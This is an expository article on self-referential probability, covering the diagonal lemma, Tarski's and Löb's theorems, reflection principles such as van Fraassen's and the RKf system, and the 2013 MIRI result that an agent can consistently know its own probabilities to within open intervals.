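# Probabilistic reflection principles and self-referential probability

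## What goes wrong when an agent assigns probabilities to its own probabilities?

A probabilistic reflection principle is a rule that ties an agent's probabilities to its beliefs about those same probabilities. For example, someone who thinks rain is 70% likely, and is certain that she thinks it about 70% likely, obeys one such rule. The subject lies between mathematical logic and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief), and self-reference makes it difficult. A language rich enough to describe an agent's own probabilities also contains variants of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", such as "the agent gives this sentence a low probability". Several natural-looking rules of self-knowledge lead to contradiction when an agent applies them to such sentences.

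Most work on probability avoids the problem by assigning probabilities only to propositions that do not themselves mention probability. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) call this usual notion "typed". They study the "typefree" notion, which has no such restriction, and note that its basic logic is still surprisingly unexplored.

The restriction is safe, but an agent that plans has to predict its own later judgments. A person who puts off a decision until test results arrive is relying on the judgment she will form after reading them, so she needs some view now of how good that judgment will be. Likewise, an agent that builds other agents and leaves work to them needs some view of how good their judgment will be. This need motivated Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, whose result is central to the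 subject. They worked it out around a week-long workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the mathematics of safe AI, and released a draft paper in March 2013. Yudkowsky's post about the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), describes AI systems that aim to build successors, or adopt new versions of their own code, that trust as much mathematics as they do.

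### How a sentence can refer to itself

Arithmetic is about numbers, so a sentence of arithmetic can refer to sentences only if they have numbers. Kurt Gödel found a way to number them. In a small example, the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives "0" the code 1 and "=" the code 5, so the string "0 = 0" has the codes 1, 5, 1. Using these codes as exponents on the first three primes and multiplying gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the string from 2430. Logicians write '0 = 0', with quotation marks, for the numeral that names this number.

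Facts about strings now become facts about numbers. In the textbook's scheme, the variables have the numbers 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶ and so on, so "x is a variable" becomes "x equals 2 to the power 12 + 2y, for some y". Checking a proof is also mechanical, so "x is provable" translates into arithmetic as "some number codes a proof of x".

Self-reference takes one more trick, and English is the easiest place to see it. Apply a phrase to its own quotation and call the result the phrase's diagonalization: "'is English' is English" is the diagonalization of "is English". Now take the phrase "has a false diagonalization" and diagonalize it:

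"Has a false diagonalization" has a false diagonalization.

This sentence attributes falsehood to the diagonalization of the phrase in quotation marks, and that diagonalization is the sentence itself. No "this sentence" was needed. The diagonal lemma is the same construction in arithmetic. For any formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D, which one can write down mechanically, such that the theory proves

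D ↔ A('D').

Here, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them, and ↔ means "if and only if". The lemma gives only a provable equivalence between D and A('D'), so they have the same truth value but not necessarily the same meaning. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against relying on a reading of D as a sentence that ascribes the property A to itself. The arguments below need only the equivalence.

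Much of formal epistemology treats "it is probable that" as an operator that attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does. Cieśliński and colleagues instead use a predicate of quoted sentences, because they want the diagonal lemma to apply. Using an operator would avoid the paradoxes, but the agent could no longer generalise freely over its own beliefs in that language.

### What a theory cannot contain or prove about itself

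The first casualty of the diagonal lemma is truth. Suppose a consistent theory had a formula True(x) that behaved as the word "true" should, so that for every sentence A the theory proved True('A') ↔ A. Apply the lemma to "not True(x)". The result is a liar sentence L for which the theory proves

L ↔ not True('L').

But L is one of the sentences A, so the theory also proves True('L') ↔ L. Together, the two equivalences imply L ↔ not L, a contradiction, so no such formula exists. This is Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich language cannot define its own truth.

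One standard response to the liar paradox is to define truth for a language only in a second, stronger language, whose own truth needs a third, and so on. Another is to let the liar sentence be neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that in languages of this second kind, no predicate can test whether a sentence is undefined, and a great many harmless properties become undefined along with the liar. It proposes keeping every sentence and asking only for its probability. The draft says that although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

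The hope is reasonable because having probability 1 is similar to being true, but not the same. Tarski's argument needs a principle as strong as "If A is true, then A", which sounds undeniable. "If I am certain of A, then A" is less convincing, since people are sometimes certain of falsehoods. Still, the requirements on certainty must be weaker than one might expect to avoid a contradiction.

Unlike truth, provability can be defined by a formula in arithmetic. Two theorems limit what a consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove using that formula.

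- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:** no such system can prove its own consistency.
- **Löb's theorem:** if such a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it already proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it can already prove, where the implication adds nothing. The system therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs are sound, since that would require proving the implication for every φ, including sentences it has not settled.

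A system's proof of its own consistency would be worthless because, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. Gödel's theorem causes trouble because of what it implies for pairs of systems. If a strong system cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker system can prove it either, so proof can justify a system's trust only in weaker systems. An agent that will hand over only to a successor it can prove sound therefore loses mathematical strength at each step, a problem researchers call the Löbian obstacle.

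### Coherent probabilities

Gödel's *first* incompleteness theorem leaves room for probabilities in mathematics. Any consistent formal system of the kind just described leaves some sentences that it can neither prove nor refute, and an agent might reasonably give these a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The assignment should still respect logic. Call an assignment P *coherent* if it gives theorems probability 1, gives contradictions probability 0, and satisfies

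P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ)

for all sentences φ and ψ. Here is a coherent assignment for two sentences that the theory leaves open:

| | ψ | not-ψ | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| not-φ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

From the table, P(φ) = 0.5, P(ψ) = 0.3 and P(φ or ψ) = 0.6, so P(φ and ψ) = 0.2. An agent that raised P(φ and not-ψ) to 0.4 but kept P(φ) at 0.5 would be incoherent, because 0.2 and 0.4 do not add up to 0.5. Coherence is a demanding ideal, since a coherent agent must assign probability 1 to every theorem, however long its proof. Such an agent already knows the trillionth digit of π.

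The definition has a small gap, which readers found in the comments on *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a guide to the 2013 paper. The three conditions as written don't let one swap the order of a conjunction, so they don't obviously force P(φ and ψ) to equal P(ψ and φ). One has to add that logically equivalent sentences get equal probability. Haim Gaifman's conditions from 1964, restated in *Logical Induction* (2016), don't have this problem. They require probability 1 for whatever the theory proves, probability 0 for whatever it refutes, and P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true. If the theory proves φ equivalent to ψ, then it also proves that exactly one of φ and not-ψ is true, so P(φ) = 1 − P(not-ψ) = P(ψ).

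A coherent assignment is the same thing as a probability distribution over *complete theories*, meaning consistent theories that settle every sentence one way or the other. The *Walkthrough* shows how to draw one at random:

1. List all the sentences of the language and begin with the axioms.
2. Take the first sentence on the list that is still open, and toss a coin weighted by its probability to decide whether to add it or its negation.
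3. Go on to the next open sentence, this time weighting the coin by the probability conditional on everything added so far, and continue in this way through the whole list.

With the numbers in the table, φ is added to the theory with probability 0.5. If φ is added, ψ is added next with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and if not-φ is added instead, ψ is added with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The final theory therefore contains ψ with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which equals P(ψ). So we can think of a coherent agent as uncertain about which complete description of the mathematical world is right.

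Each complete theory has a model, a structure in which all its sentences are true. The standard model of arithmetic is the ordinary natural numbers. A nonstandard model satisfies the same axioms but also contains infinite numbers, which are larger than each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and whose reciprocals are infinitesimal. No axiom system for arithmetic can exclude the nonstandard models, so a coherent agent may assign them some probability.

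### A probability and the expression for it

The agent cannot yet reason about P, because its language needs a symbol for it. The new symbol is also written P, so the two uses are easy to confuse. P(φ) is a number, the probability that the agent actually assigns to φ. P('φ') is an expression in the language, the new symbol applied to the code number of φ. This expression can appear in sentences such as "P('φ') = 0.9", which are true or false like any others, and the agent assigns probabilities to them too.

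Coherence alone does not make an agent's beliefs about its probabilities match those probabilities. The *Walkthrough* notes that P can be perfectly coherent, give φ probability 1, and give probability 0 to "P('φ') = 1". Such an agent is certain of φ and also certain that it is not certain of φ. This breaks no law of logic, because logic allows the symbol P to stand for any function, including somebody else's beliefs. A reflection principle is any further condition that makes the symbol stand, more or less accurately, for the agent's own probabilities.

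Gödel defined provability in arithmetic, but not every P can be defined there, so the new symbol cannot always be avoided. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that arithmetic cannot define any probability function of a kind that Gaifman and Marc Snir introduced. These functions give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood, so a definition of "x has probability 1" would also define arithmetical truth. Instead of defining P in arithmetic, the 2013 paper adds it to the language as a primitive symbol.

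### The 30% sentence

Yudkowsky's post gives the example that makes the trouble visible: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call it G. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "P(x) < 0.3", provides the formal version, a sentence for which the theory proves

G ↔ P('G') < 0.3.

Suppose the agent gives G a probability of 29%. That is below 30%, so G is true, and an agent that can see it assigns 29% should be certain of G. If the agent gives G 31% instead, G is false, and an agent that can see it assigns 31% should lower the probability to zero. The extremes have the same problem, since G is false if the agent assigns it 100% and true if the agent assigns it 0%. Whatever probability the agent assigns, seeing that probability seems to give the agent a reason to change it.

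The argument depends on the phrase "if the agent can see". Without that assumption, a coherent agent can assign G a probability of 29%. The theory proves that G is equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3", so the agent must give both the same probability. It therefore thinks it 71% likely that its own probability for G is 30% or more. This belief is badly mistaken but coherent, so the contradiction requires both coherence and accurate self-knowledge.

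*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives an everyday version of this puzzle, in which you must assign a probability to the claim "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". You can give any answer today without contradiction, because the claim is only about the probability you assign tomorrow. But at 10am tomorrow, being confident that the claim is true would make it false, and being confident that it is false would make it true. The paper compares sentences of this form to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged on a day when he does not expect it.

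The liar can only be true or false, and both fail, whereas an agent can assign G any probability from 0 to 1. The agent has reason to raise its probability if it is below 30% and to lower it otherwise, so the only place it could settle is 30%. But G is false at exactly 30%, so an agent that knew its probability exactly would have to change it again. Christiano proposed letting the agent know its probability only to within an interval around 30%, which can be arbitrarily narrow but must have some width.

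## Which principles of self-knowledge are contradictory?

### Exact self-knowledge

G caused trouble because the agent "can see" its own probability. Exact self-knowledge is one way to make this precise: if P(φ) = p, then P gives probability 1 to the statement "P('φ') = p". No coherent assignment satisfies this principle for every sentence. G is provably equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3", so a coherent agent gives both the same probability, p.

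- If p < 0.3, the agent is certain that P('G') = p, and so certain that P('G') < 0.3. Then P(G) = 1, which is not below 0.3.
- If p = 0.3, the agent is certain that P('G') = 0.3, and so certain that "P('G') < 0.3" is false. Then P(G) = 0, which is not 0.3.
- If p > 0.3, the agent is again certain that "P('G') < 0.3" is false. Then P(G) = 0, which is not above 0.3.

All three cases of the proof use only the agent's certainty about which side of 0.3 its probability lies on, so the agent need not know p exactly. Campbell-Moore's doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), proves the result from this weaker assumption, using a sentence about the threshold 1/2.

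A contradiction arises even if the agent is only more than 50% confident, rather than certain, of the right answer about whether one of its probabilities is below a threshold. Schechter describes a paradox of this kind, due to the philosopher Michael Caie, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*. Take a sentence H equivalent to "P('H') < 0.5". If P(H) is 0.5 or more, the agent is more than 50% confident that it is, and so more than 50% confident that H is false, which makes P(H) less than 0.5. If P(H) is below 0.5, the agent is more than 50% confident that it is, and so more than 50% confident of H, which makes P(H) greater than 0.5. A coherent agent therefore cannot always be more than 50% confident of the right answer to such questions.

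### A minimal system of laws

Exact self-knowledge describes an agent from outside. An agent that reasons about itself also needs laws of probability in its own language, which it can use as premises. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, the journal version of their 2022 paper, propose a minimal set of such laws. They call the system RKf, for "Reflexive Kolmogorov Finite", after Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability its standard axioms in 1933. In words, its axioms and its one special rule are:

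- The usual laws of the natural and rational numbers hold.
- P gives each sentence a single number between 0 and 1.
- A purely mathematical statement, one without the symbol P, has probability 1 exactly when it is true.
- P('φ or ψ') is at least as large as P('φ') and P('ψ').
- P('φ or ψ') = P('φ') + P('ψ') − P('φ and ψ').
- P('not-φ') = 1 − P('φ').
- *Necessitation:* from a proof of φ, one may infer P('φ') = 1.

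The third axiom rules out uncertainty about arithmetic, so any uncertainty in RKf concerns sentences that mention P or, if the language includes them, empirical sentences.

The language of RKf has no word for "necessary", so Necessitation replaces Kolmogorov's requirement that necessary truths have probability 1. Cieśliński and colleagues argue that the laws of mathematics are necessary and that the norms of rational probability presumably are too, so whatever follows from them is also necessary. The rule therefore applies to every theorem, including theorems about P.

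They do not accept *factivity*, the principle that if P('φ') = 1, then φ. Adding it to RKf would produce a contradiction that David Kaplan and Richard Montague discovered in 1960. An agent is *certain* of φ if it gives φ probability 1. Let U be a sentence equivalent to "P('U') < 1", or "the agent is not certain of this sentence". Suppose the agent is certain of U. Then by factivity U is true, so the agent is not certain of U. The supposition is therefore false, and the agent is not certain of U. This is equivalent to U, so the system has proved U, and by necessitation the agent is certain of U, which is a contradiction.

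A consistent theory cannot keep both principles. For truth, the choice between them is hard, and logicians have developed theories that drop one or the other. For probability, it is easier to drop factivity, because people can be certain of falsehoods. Cieśliński and colleagues know of only one principle in the literature that would imply factivity: regularity, which gives probability 1 only to necessary truths. Most philosophers reject regularity, since it seems reasonable to be certain of a simple observation that could have turned out otherwise.

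### Introspection as a law

Only one of the following four laws about an agent's knowledge of its own certainty is consistent with RKf, and U explains why the other three are not. *Positive introspection* says that if the agent is certain of φ, then it is certain that it is certain of φ. *Negative introspection* says that if the agent is not certain of φ, then it is certain that it is not certain of φ. The other two laws are the converses of these.

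| Law | What it implies about U | Consistent with RKf? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive introspection: if certain of φ, then certain of being certain of φ | P('U') < 1 | No |
| Its converse: if certain of being certain of φ, then certain of φ | P('U') > 0 | Yes |
| Negative introspection: if not certain of φ, then certain of not being certain of φ | P('U') = 1 | No |
| Its converse: if certain of not being certain of φ, then not certain of φ | P('U') < 1 | No |

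Under positive introspection, if the agent is certain of U, then it is certain that it is certain of U. But "the agent is certain of U" is equivalent to not-U, so the agent would be certain of both U and not-U, which the axioms forbid. This proves that the agent is not certain of U, which is equivalent to U, so necessitation makes the agent certain of U, a contradiction. Under negative introspection, an agent that was not certain of U would be certain that it was not, and so certain of U. This proves that the agent is certain of U, which is equivalent to not-U, so necessitation makes the agent certain of not-U as well.

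The converse of positive introspection implies only that U does not have probability 0. This neither proves nor refutes U, so necessitation does not apply to U or its negation. Cieśliński and colleagues give a general proof that this converse is consistent with RKf. RKf can therefore consistently include a law that an agent is right whenever it is certain that it is certain, but not the corresponding law for certainty that it is uncertain.

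These results are about laws that the agent accepts. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the results do not rule out positive introspection being true of an agent. For example, an agent that gives U a probability of 0.5 satisfies the law for U because it is not certain of U. The contradiction arises only when the law is an axiom, since necessitation then applies to everything that follows from it. Exact self-knowledge, by contrast, is false of every coherent agent, whatever the agent believes about itself.

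Whenever RKf proves a sentence, it can also prove that the sentence has probability 1. But no consistent system S that contains RKf, including RKf itself, can prove the general statement "whatever S proves has probability 1". Cieśliński and colleagues show this with a diagonal sentence, but the sentence "0 = 1" is enough. S proves that "0 = 1" has probability 0, so if it also proved the general statement, it could prove that "0 = 1" is not provable in S. S would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

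Weakening truth to probability 1 therefore does not get around Gödel's theorem. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a consistent system could prove a conditional version, in which φ has probability 1 given that the system proves φ, whenever that condition has a probability above 0. Applied to "0 = 1", this version would make the agent certain that the system is consistent. Since RKf lacks factivity, the system could not use that certainty to prove its own consistency, so the argument from Gödel's theorem does not settle the question.

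RKf is *conservative* over its mathematics: its theory of numbers can already prove every purely mathematical statement that RKf proves. All of RKf's theorems are also true over the ordinary numbers when P is suitably interpreted. A stronger system by the same three philosophers, with an additivity axiom for infinitely many alternatives, lacks this second property. However, the consistency of RKf does not show that interesting agents satisfy it, because the consistency proof uses a P that takes only the values 0 and 1, which describes an agent with no uncertainty.

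### Deferring to a later self

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed the best-known rule for relating an agent's present beliefs to its later ones. Write P₀ for an agent's probabilities today and P₁ for its probabilities tomorrow. His reflection principle is

P₀(φ | P₁('φ') = r) = r,

where the bar means "given that". The principle applies whenever P₀ gives the condition a probability above 0. It makes today's probability equal to the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely the agent considers each. If you think there is a 40% chance that tomorrow you will be 90% confident of rain at the weekend, and a 60% chance that you will be 20% confident, then today you should be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% confident.

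David Christensen's 1991 counterexample to van Fraassen's principle involves a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will have taken LSQ by tomorrow, the principle requires you to be 99% confident today that you can fly, but you shouldn't be. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample, including one by William Talbott in which the future self merely forgets. If you are eating spaghetti and know that later you will remember only that you eat it for one dinner in ten, the principle requires you to be 10% confident that you are eating spaghetti now.

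Van Fraassen had supported the principle with a Dutch book argument, which shows that anyone who breaks a rule will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the drug example, you think today that it is 1% likely that you can fly, so you willingly sell a bookmaker a ticket for one cent that pays a dollar if you can. Tomorrow, on LSQ, you pay 99 cents for an identical ticket. You have lost 98 cents whether or not you can fly, but it is hard to see what you did wrong today. Briggs concludes that this kind of Dutch book exposes only "self-doubt", a possibly well-founded suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent.

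Briggs therefore restricts the principle to agents who are certain that they will learn only truths and will respond to them by *conditionalization*, which means adopting the probabilities they already had given the new evidence. This version handles LSQ and the spaghetti, and it follows from the laws of probability with some idealising assumptions. One of these is that the agent knows its own present conditional probabilities exactly. As Briggs notes, that assumption implies the same-time version of reflection:

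P(φ | P('φ') = r) = r, whenever "P('φ') = r" has a probability above 0.

Drugs and forgetting pose no problem for the same-time version of van Fraassen's reflection principle, which concerns an agent's present probabilities, and he called this part of the principle "uncontroversial". This version is very close to exact self-knowledge. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) states reflection for all of an agent's probabilities at once and shows that, if reflection covers propositions about the agent's own beliefs, the same-time version is equivalent to the agent being certain of its own probabilities.

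Cieśliński and colleagues prove that the same-time version is inconsistent with RKf. The proof uses U again:

1. Suppose "P('U') = 1" has a probability above 0. By the principle with r = 1, U has probability 1 given that P('U') = 1.
2. But if P('U') = 1, then U is false, so U has probability 0 given that P('U') = 1. This contradicts step 1, so "P('U') = 1" has probability 0.
3. "P('U') = 1" is equivalent to not-U, so not-U has probability 0 and U has probability 1.
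4. The system has now proved that P('U') = 1. By necessitation, "P('U') = 1" has probability 1, which contradicts step 2.

Even without necessitation, an agent can obey the principle only by giving probability 0 to "P('G') = r" for every number r, including the correct one. If r is below 0.3, then "P('G') = r" makes G true, so the probability of G given this condition is 1, not r. If r is 0.3 or more, the condition makes G false, so the probability is 0, again not r.

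This suggests replacing exact values with intervals. Campbell-Moore considers the principle that, given that a later probability for φ will lie in [a, b], the present probability of φ also lies in [a, b], and proves by a diagonal argument that this is inconsistent too. The contradiction is quick to find with a version of G that is true exactly when tomorrow's probability for G is below 0.3. Given that tomorrow's probability for G will be in [0.3, 1], G is false and has probability 0, which is outside the interval. So the agent must give this condition probability 0. The agent is then certain that tomorrow's probability for G will be below 0.3, and hence certain of G. But the agent is also certain that tomorrow's probability will be in [0, 0.3], and given that, G still has probability 1, which is outside that interval.

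A principle of this conditional form is still contradictory if its intervals leave out their endpoints. By the same reasoning, the agent must give probability 0 to a value above 0.3 and to a value below 0.3, so it is certain that the value will be exactly 0.3. It is then certain that G is false, although it is also certain that tomorrow's probability will lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The principle in the 2013 paper by Christiano and his co-authors uses open intervals and avoids this contradiction because it limits what the agent believes about its probability for φ and does not fix the probability of φ given such a belief.

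### When nothing has been learned

Van Fraassen's original principle relates two different times, so the inconsistency of the same-time version does not refute it directly. Cieśliński and colleagues think the inconsistency still counts against the original. An agent may correctly be certain today that by tomorrow it will have learned nothing and will have no reason to change its mind. For such an agent, the difference in time should not matter. They prove that if the agent accepts van Fraassen's principle as a law alongside RKf, it cannot be certain that its probabilities will stay the same.

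Consider a sentence T equivalent to "tomorrow the agent will not be certain of T". The principle requires the agent to give T probability 1 today, conditional on being certain of T tomorrow. But T is false under that condition, so the agent must give probability 0 to being certain of T tomorrow. It is therefore certain of T today. If it were also certain that its beliefs would not change, it would expect to be certain of T tomorrow, which is a contradiction.

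The argument proves more than Cieśliński and colleagues claim. The system proves that the agent is certain of T today, so by necessitation the agent is certain of that fact. The agent also gives probability 0 to being certain of T tomorrow. It must therefore give probability 0 to the hypothesis that all its probabilities will stay the same. This answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain that their beliefs will stay the same, because the agent has to be sure that it will change its mind about T, even on a day when nothing happens. The exceptions for drugs and forgetting don't help, since this agent expects neither.

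A more promising reply is that the agent need only expect to change its mind about odd sentences like T, and can still be certain that its view of the weather will not change. Spohn states the reflection principle only for "worldly" propositions, which concern empirical matters outside the agent's own beliefs, and T is not one of them. The argument of Cieśliński and colleagues therefore counts against reflection as a law for every sentence of a self-referential language, but not against the principle for worldly propositions. The restriction is a serious drawback for Christiano, Yudkowsky and their colleagues, who wanted an agent that could trust a successor's mathematics, because Spohn excludes mathematics along with self-knowledge.

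### Are the principles at fault, or the self-reference?

The principles so far are fairly strong, so one might hope that a weaker one would survive. Schechter shows how little it takes to produce a contradiction. Write Cr(A) for the *rational* credence in A, the degree of belief that an ideally rational thinker would have. The principle is

Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0.

One contradictory principle of self-knowledge is that it is never rational to give any credence to "A is true, and the rational credence in A is zero". This resembles G. E. Moore's observation that there is something absurd about believing "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". The principle follows from several well-known reflection principles, including some that philosophers designed to avoid the problems of stronger ones. To derive the contradiction, write Cr(A) for the rational credence in A, and let Z be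 a sentence equivalent to "Cr(Z) = 0". By the principle, the credence in "Z and Cr(Z) = 0" is 0. That conjunction is equivalent to Z, so Cr(Z) = 0. Since Z is equivalent to "Cr(Z) = 0", we have proved Z, and the rational credence in something we have proved cannot be 0.

Schechter takes seriously the objection that this is just the liar paradox again, but thinks it premature. Its reasoning is that almost any notion leads to paradox if one builds the right sentence, and that whatever solves the liar should solve the rest. Some popular solutions to the liar give up proof by contradiction, or the law that every sentence is either true or not true. The proof about Z uses neither of these and relies only on simple facts about "and" and some very plausible claims about credence. Accepting the contradiction doesn't help much, because with a similar sentence Schechter derives rational credence 1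 in any claim. One can still deny that Z has a rational credence, or divide credence into levels so that no level applies to sentences about itself, but both moves abandon the idea of a single rational credence function that covers every meaningful sentence.

Cieśliński and colleagues mention the possibility that sentences referring to their own probability should have no probability, just as some sets of points are too irregular to have a size in measure theory. Campbell-Moore gives reasons to doubt that the troublesome sentences can be separated off so neatly. Suppose Smith, a candidate for Prime Minister, says he has little confidence in any statement the election's winner makes that day. If Smith wins, his remark is partly about itself, though neither its wording nor anything Smith knew when he made it reveals that.

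Another of Campbell-Moore's examples, adapted from Hilary Greaves, uses no self-referring sentences. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss will promote her only if she is less than 50% confident that he will. She cannot hide her confidence. "Alice will be promoted" is an ordinary prediction, so no restriction on self-referential sentences would exclude it. Yet if Alice knows her boss's rule and whether her confidence is below 50%, she cannot be coherent, for the same reason as with H.

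Her promotion is also a worldly matter, so Spohn's restriction doesn't exclude this case either. Suppose the boss will decide by how confident of promotion she is tomorrow, and that she is sure to be promoted if she is 40% confident. Then her probability of promotion today, given that she will be 40% confident tomorrow, should be 100%, but van Fraassen's principle requires 40%. So at least exact self-knowledge and van Fraassen's principle are partly at fault themselves, since they fail in situations that require no logical trick.

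In 2005, Andy Egan and Adam Elga defended self-knowledge in cases like Alice's. They argued that a rational person should never believe that she is an "anti-expert", someone whose opinions on a subject are reliably wrong. On their view, Alice should therefore refuse to believe that her boss follows this rule, whatever the evidence. Campbell-Moore points out that an agent cannot avoid the problem this way with sentences like G. Arithmetic proves that G is equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3", and a coherent agent has to be certain of what arithmetic proves.

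## How do open intervals restore consistency?

A coherent agent can avoid these contradictions only by knowing less about its own probabilities. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found that it has to give up surprisingly little of this knowledge.

### The outer reflection principle

Their agent satisfies the following condition for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

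This is the *outer reflection principle*. If P(φ) is 0.7, for example, the agent is certain that P('φ') lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. The endpoints are rational because the language has a name for every rational number but not for every real one. They may be below 0 or above 1, so a probability of exactly 1 counts as strictly between 0.99 and 1.01. The principle is called "outer" because it starts from the actual number P(φ), which belongs to an outside description of the agent and not to the agent's own language.

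Several readers of the 2013 draft were uneasy that the principle was stated as "if … then" rather than "if and only if". In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one commenter compared it with theories of truth that keep only the "if A, then True('A')" half of Tarski's True('A') ↔ A. Such a theory may count too many sentences as true, even some sentence together with its negation. The worry was that P might satisfy the reflection principle just as trivially, by giving probability 1 to every claim of the form "a < P('φ') < b", including the false ones. Christiano's team replied that coherence rules this out. P is a function, so P('φ') has only one value, and a coherent agent cannot be certain that this value is both below and above 0.5.

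The reply also pointed out that the principle already contains a converse of sorts, its contrapositive:

if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To derive it, suppose P(φ) is outside the closed interval, say greater than b. Then P(φ) lies strictly between b and 2, so the agent is certain that P('φ') is greater than b. It therefore gives probability 0 to P('φ') being between a and b. The same argument works if P(φ) is less than a.

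One reader found this form the strangest part of the result because the condition on the left is so weak. If the agent assigns even a one-in-a-million probability to P('φ') being between 0.2 and 0.4 inclusive, then P(φ) is in that range.

The strict inequalities have become non-strict because the proof requires an open interval around any number outside the original interval, and the two intervals must not overlap. If the original interval is the closed one from 0.2 to 0.4, this is always possible, because any number outside it is some distance away. With the open interval from 0.2 to 0.4, the number could be 0.4 itself, and every open interval around 0.4 overlaps the original one.

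A more persistent commenter worried about "leaving money on the table", and would have accepted the small error if someone had shown that nothing better was possible. There are four ways to combine the direction of the conditional with the kind of interval, and an agent can have only two of them:

| | Open interval (a < x < b) | Closed interval (a ≤ x ≤ b) |
|---|---|---|
| If P(φ) is in the interval, the agent is certain that P('φ') is | The outer reflection principle | Contradictory, because of G |
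| If the agent is certain that P('φ') is in the interval, P(φ) is | Incompatible with the outer principle, because of U | Follows from the outer principle |

The closed version of the principle fails because a single point is a closed interval. An agent with P(G) = 0.3 would know that value exactly, and the earlier contradiction about G would return. Christiano's team reported that they had tried closed intervals "a fair bit" with "no luck so far", and this argument explains why they failed.

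No coherent agent can satisfy the open-interval principle in both directions, as the *Walkthrough* shows with the sentence U, which is equivalent to "P('U') < 1". If P(U) were below 1, the outer principle would make the agent certain that P('U') < 1, and so certain of U, which is a contradiction. So P(U) = 1. But then the agent is also certain that P('U') < 1, which violates the open version of the converse because P(U) is not below 1.

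The agent can't avoid accepting slightly too many claims with "<" and slightly too few with "≤". Christiano's team considered this a minor drawback, since programmers already know not to rely on exact comparisons between the rounded decimals that computers store.

### The theorem

The main theorem of the 2013 paper shows that the principle is consistent, which avoiding the known contradictions would not prove, since another sentence might still lead to one. The theorem starts with a language L that can number its own sentences and name the rational numbers, and a consistent theory T in L that proves the usual facts about the rationals. T can be as weak as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, or as strong as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Adding the symbol P to L gives a language L'. There is then a coherent assignment P, defined on all sentences of L', that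 gives T probability 1 and satisfies the outer reflection principle for every sentence of L'.

One might hope to prove this by writing down a suitable P. A commenter suggested giving probability 1 to whatever T proves, 0 to whatever it refutes and 0.5 to everything else. The reply was a counterexample from set theory. Without the axiom of choice among its axioms, set theory settles none of these three statements:

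- The axiom of choice is false.
- The axiom of choice is true and the continuum hypothesis is false.
- The axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis are both true.

If three sentences each get 0.5 and exactly one of them holds, their probabilities add up to 1.5 when they should add up to 1. Sentences like G cause further trouble, since some of the sentences that T leaves open are equivalent to the claim that their own probability is not 0.5. Adjusting P to fit one such sentence changes the facts about P, which may change the right probability for others. The team needed a way to choose all the values together, and used a *fixed-point theorem*, which guarantees that some kinds of map send at least one point to itself.

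### The proof

We first consider G alone. Suppose an agent believes, rightly or wrongly, that P('G') is within any given distance of some number q. What probability can this agent give to G?

- If q is below 0.3, the agent is certain that P('G') < 0.3, so it gives G probability 1.
- If q is above 0.3, the agent is certain that P('G') > 0.3, so it gives G probability 0.
- If q is exactly 0.3, the agent's belief leaves open which side of 0.3 P('G') is on, so it can give G any probability from 0 to 1.

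On a square with q along the bottom and the agent's probability for G up the side, the graph runs along the top edge as far as q = 0.3, drops vertically to the bottom, and continues along the bottom edge. The agent is right about itself where its probability for G equals q, which is the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The diagonal crosses the vertical drop at a height of 0.3, so the solution is to give G probability 0.3. If the agent knew its probability exactly, it would have to give G probability 0 at q = 0.3. The vertical part of the graph would disappear and the diagonal would no longer meet the graph, so there would be no solution.

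*Infinitesimally False*, an essay about a logic in which sentences can be partly true, uses a similar picture for the liar sentence. A continuous line from one side of the square to the other has to cross the diagonal somewhere. One of the commenters on the 2013 post had once built an electrical version by connecting the output of a NOT gate, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, to its own input. He had suspected that it would flip back and forth, but the voltage settled somewhere between 0 and 1.

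The full proof, which the *Walkthrough* sketches, does the same for every sentence of L' at once.

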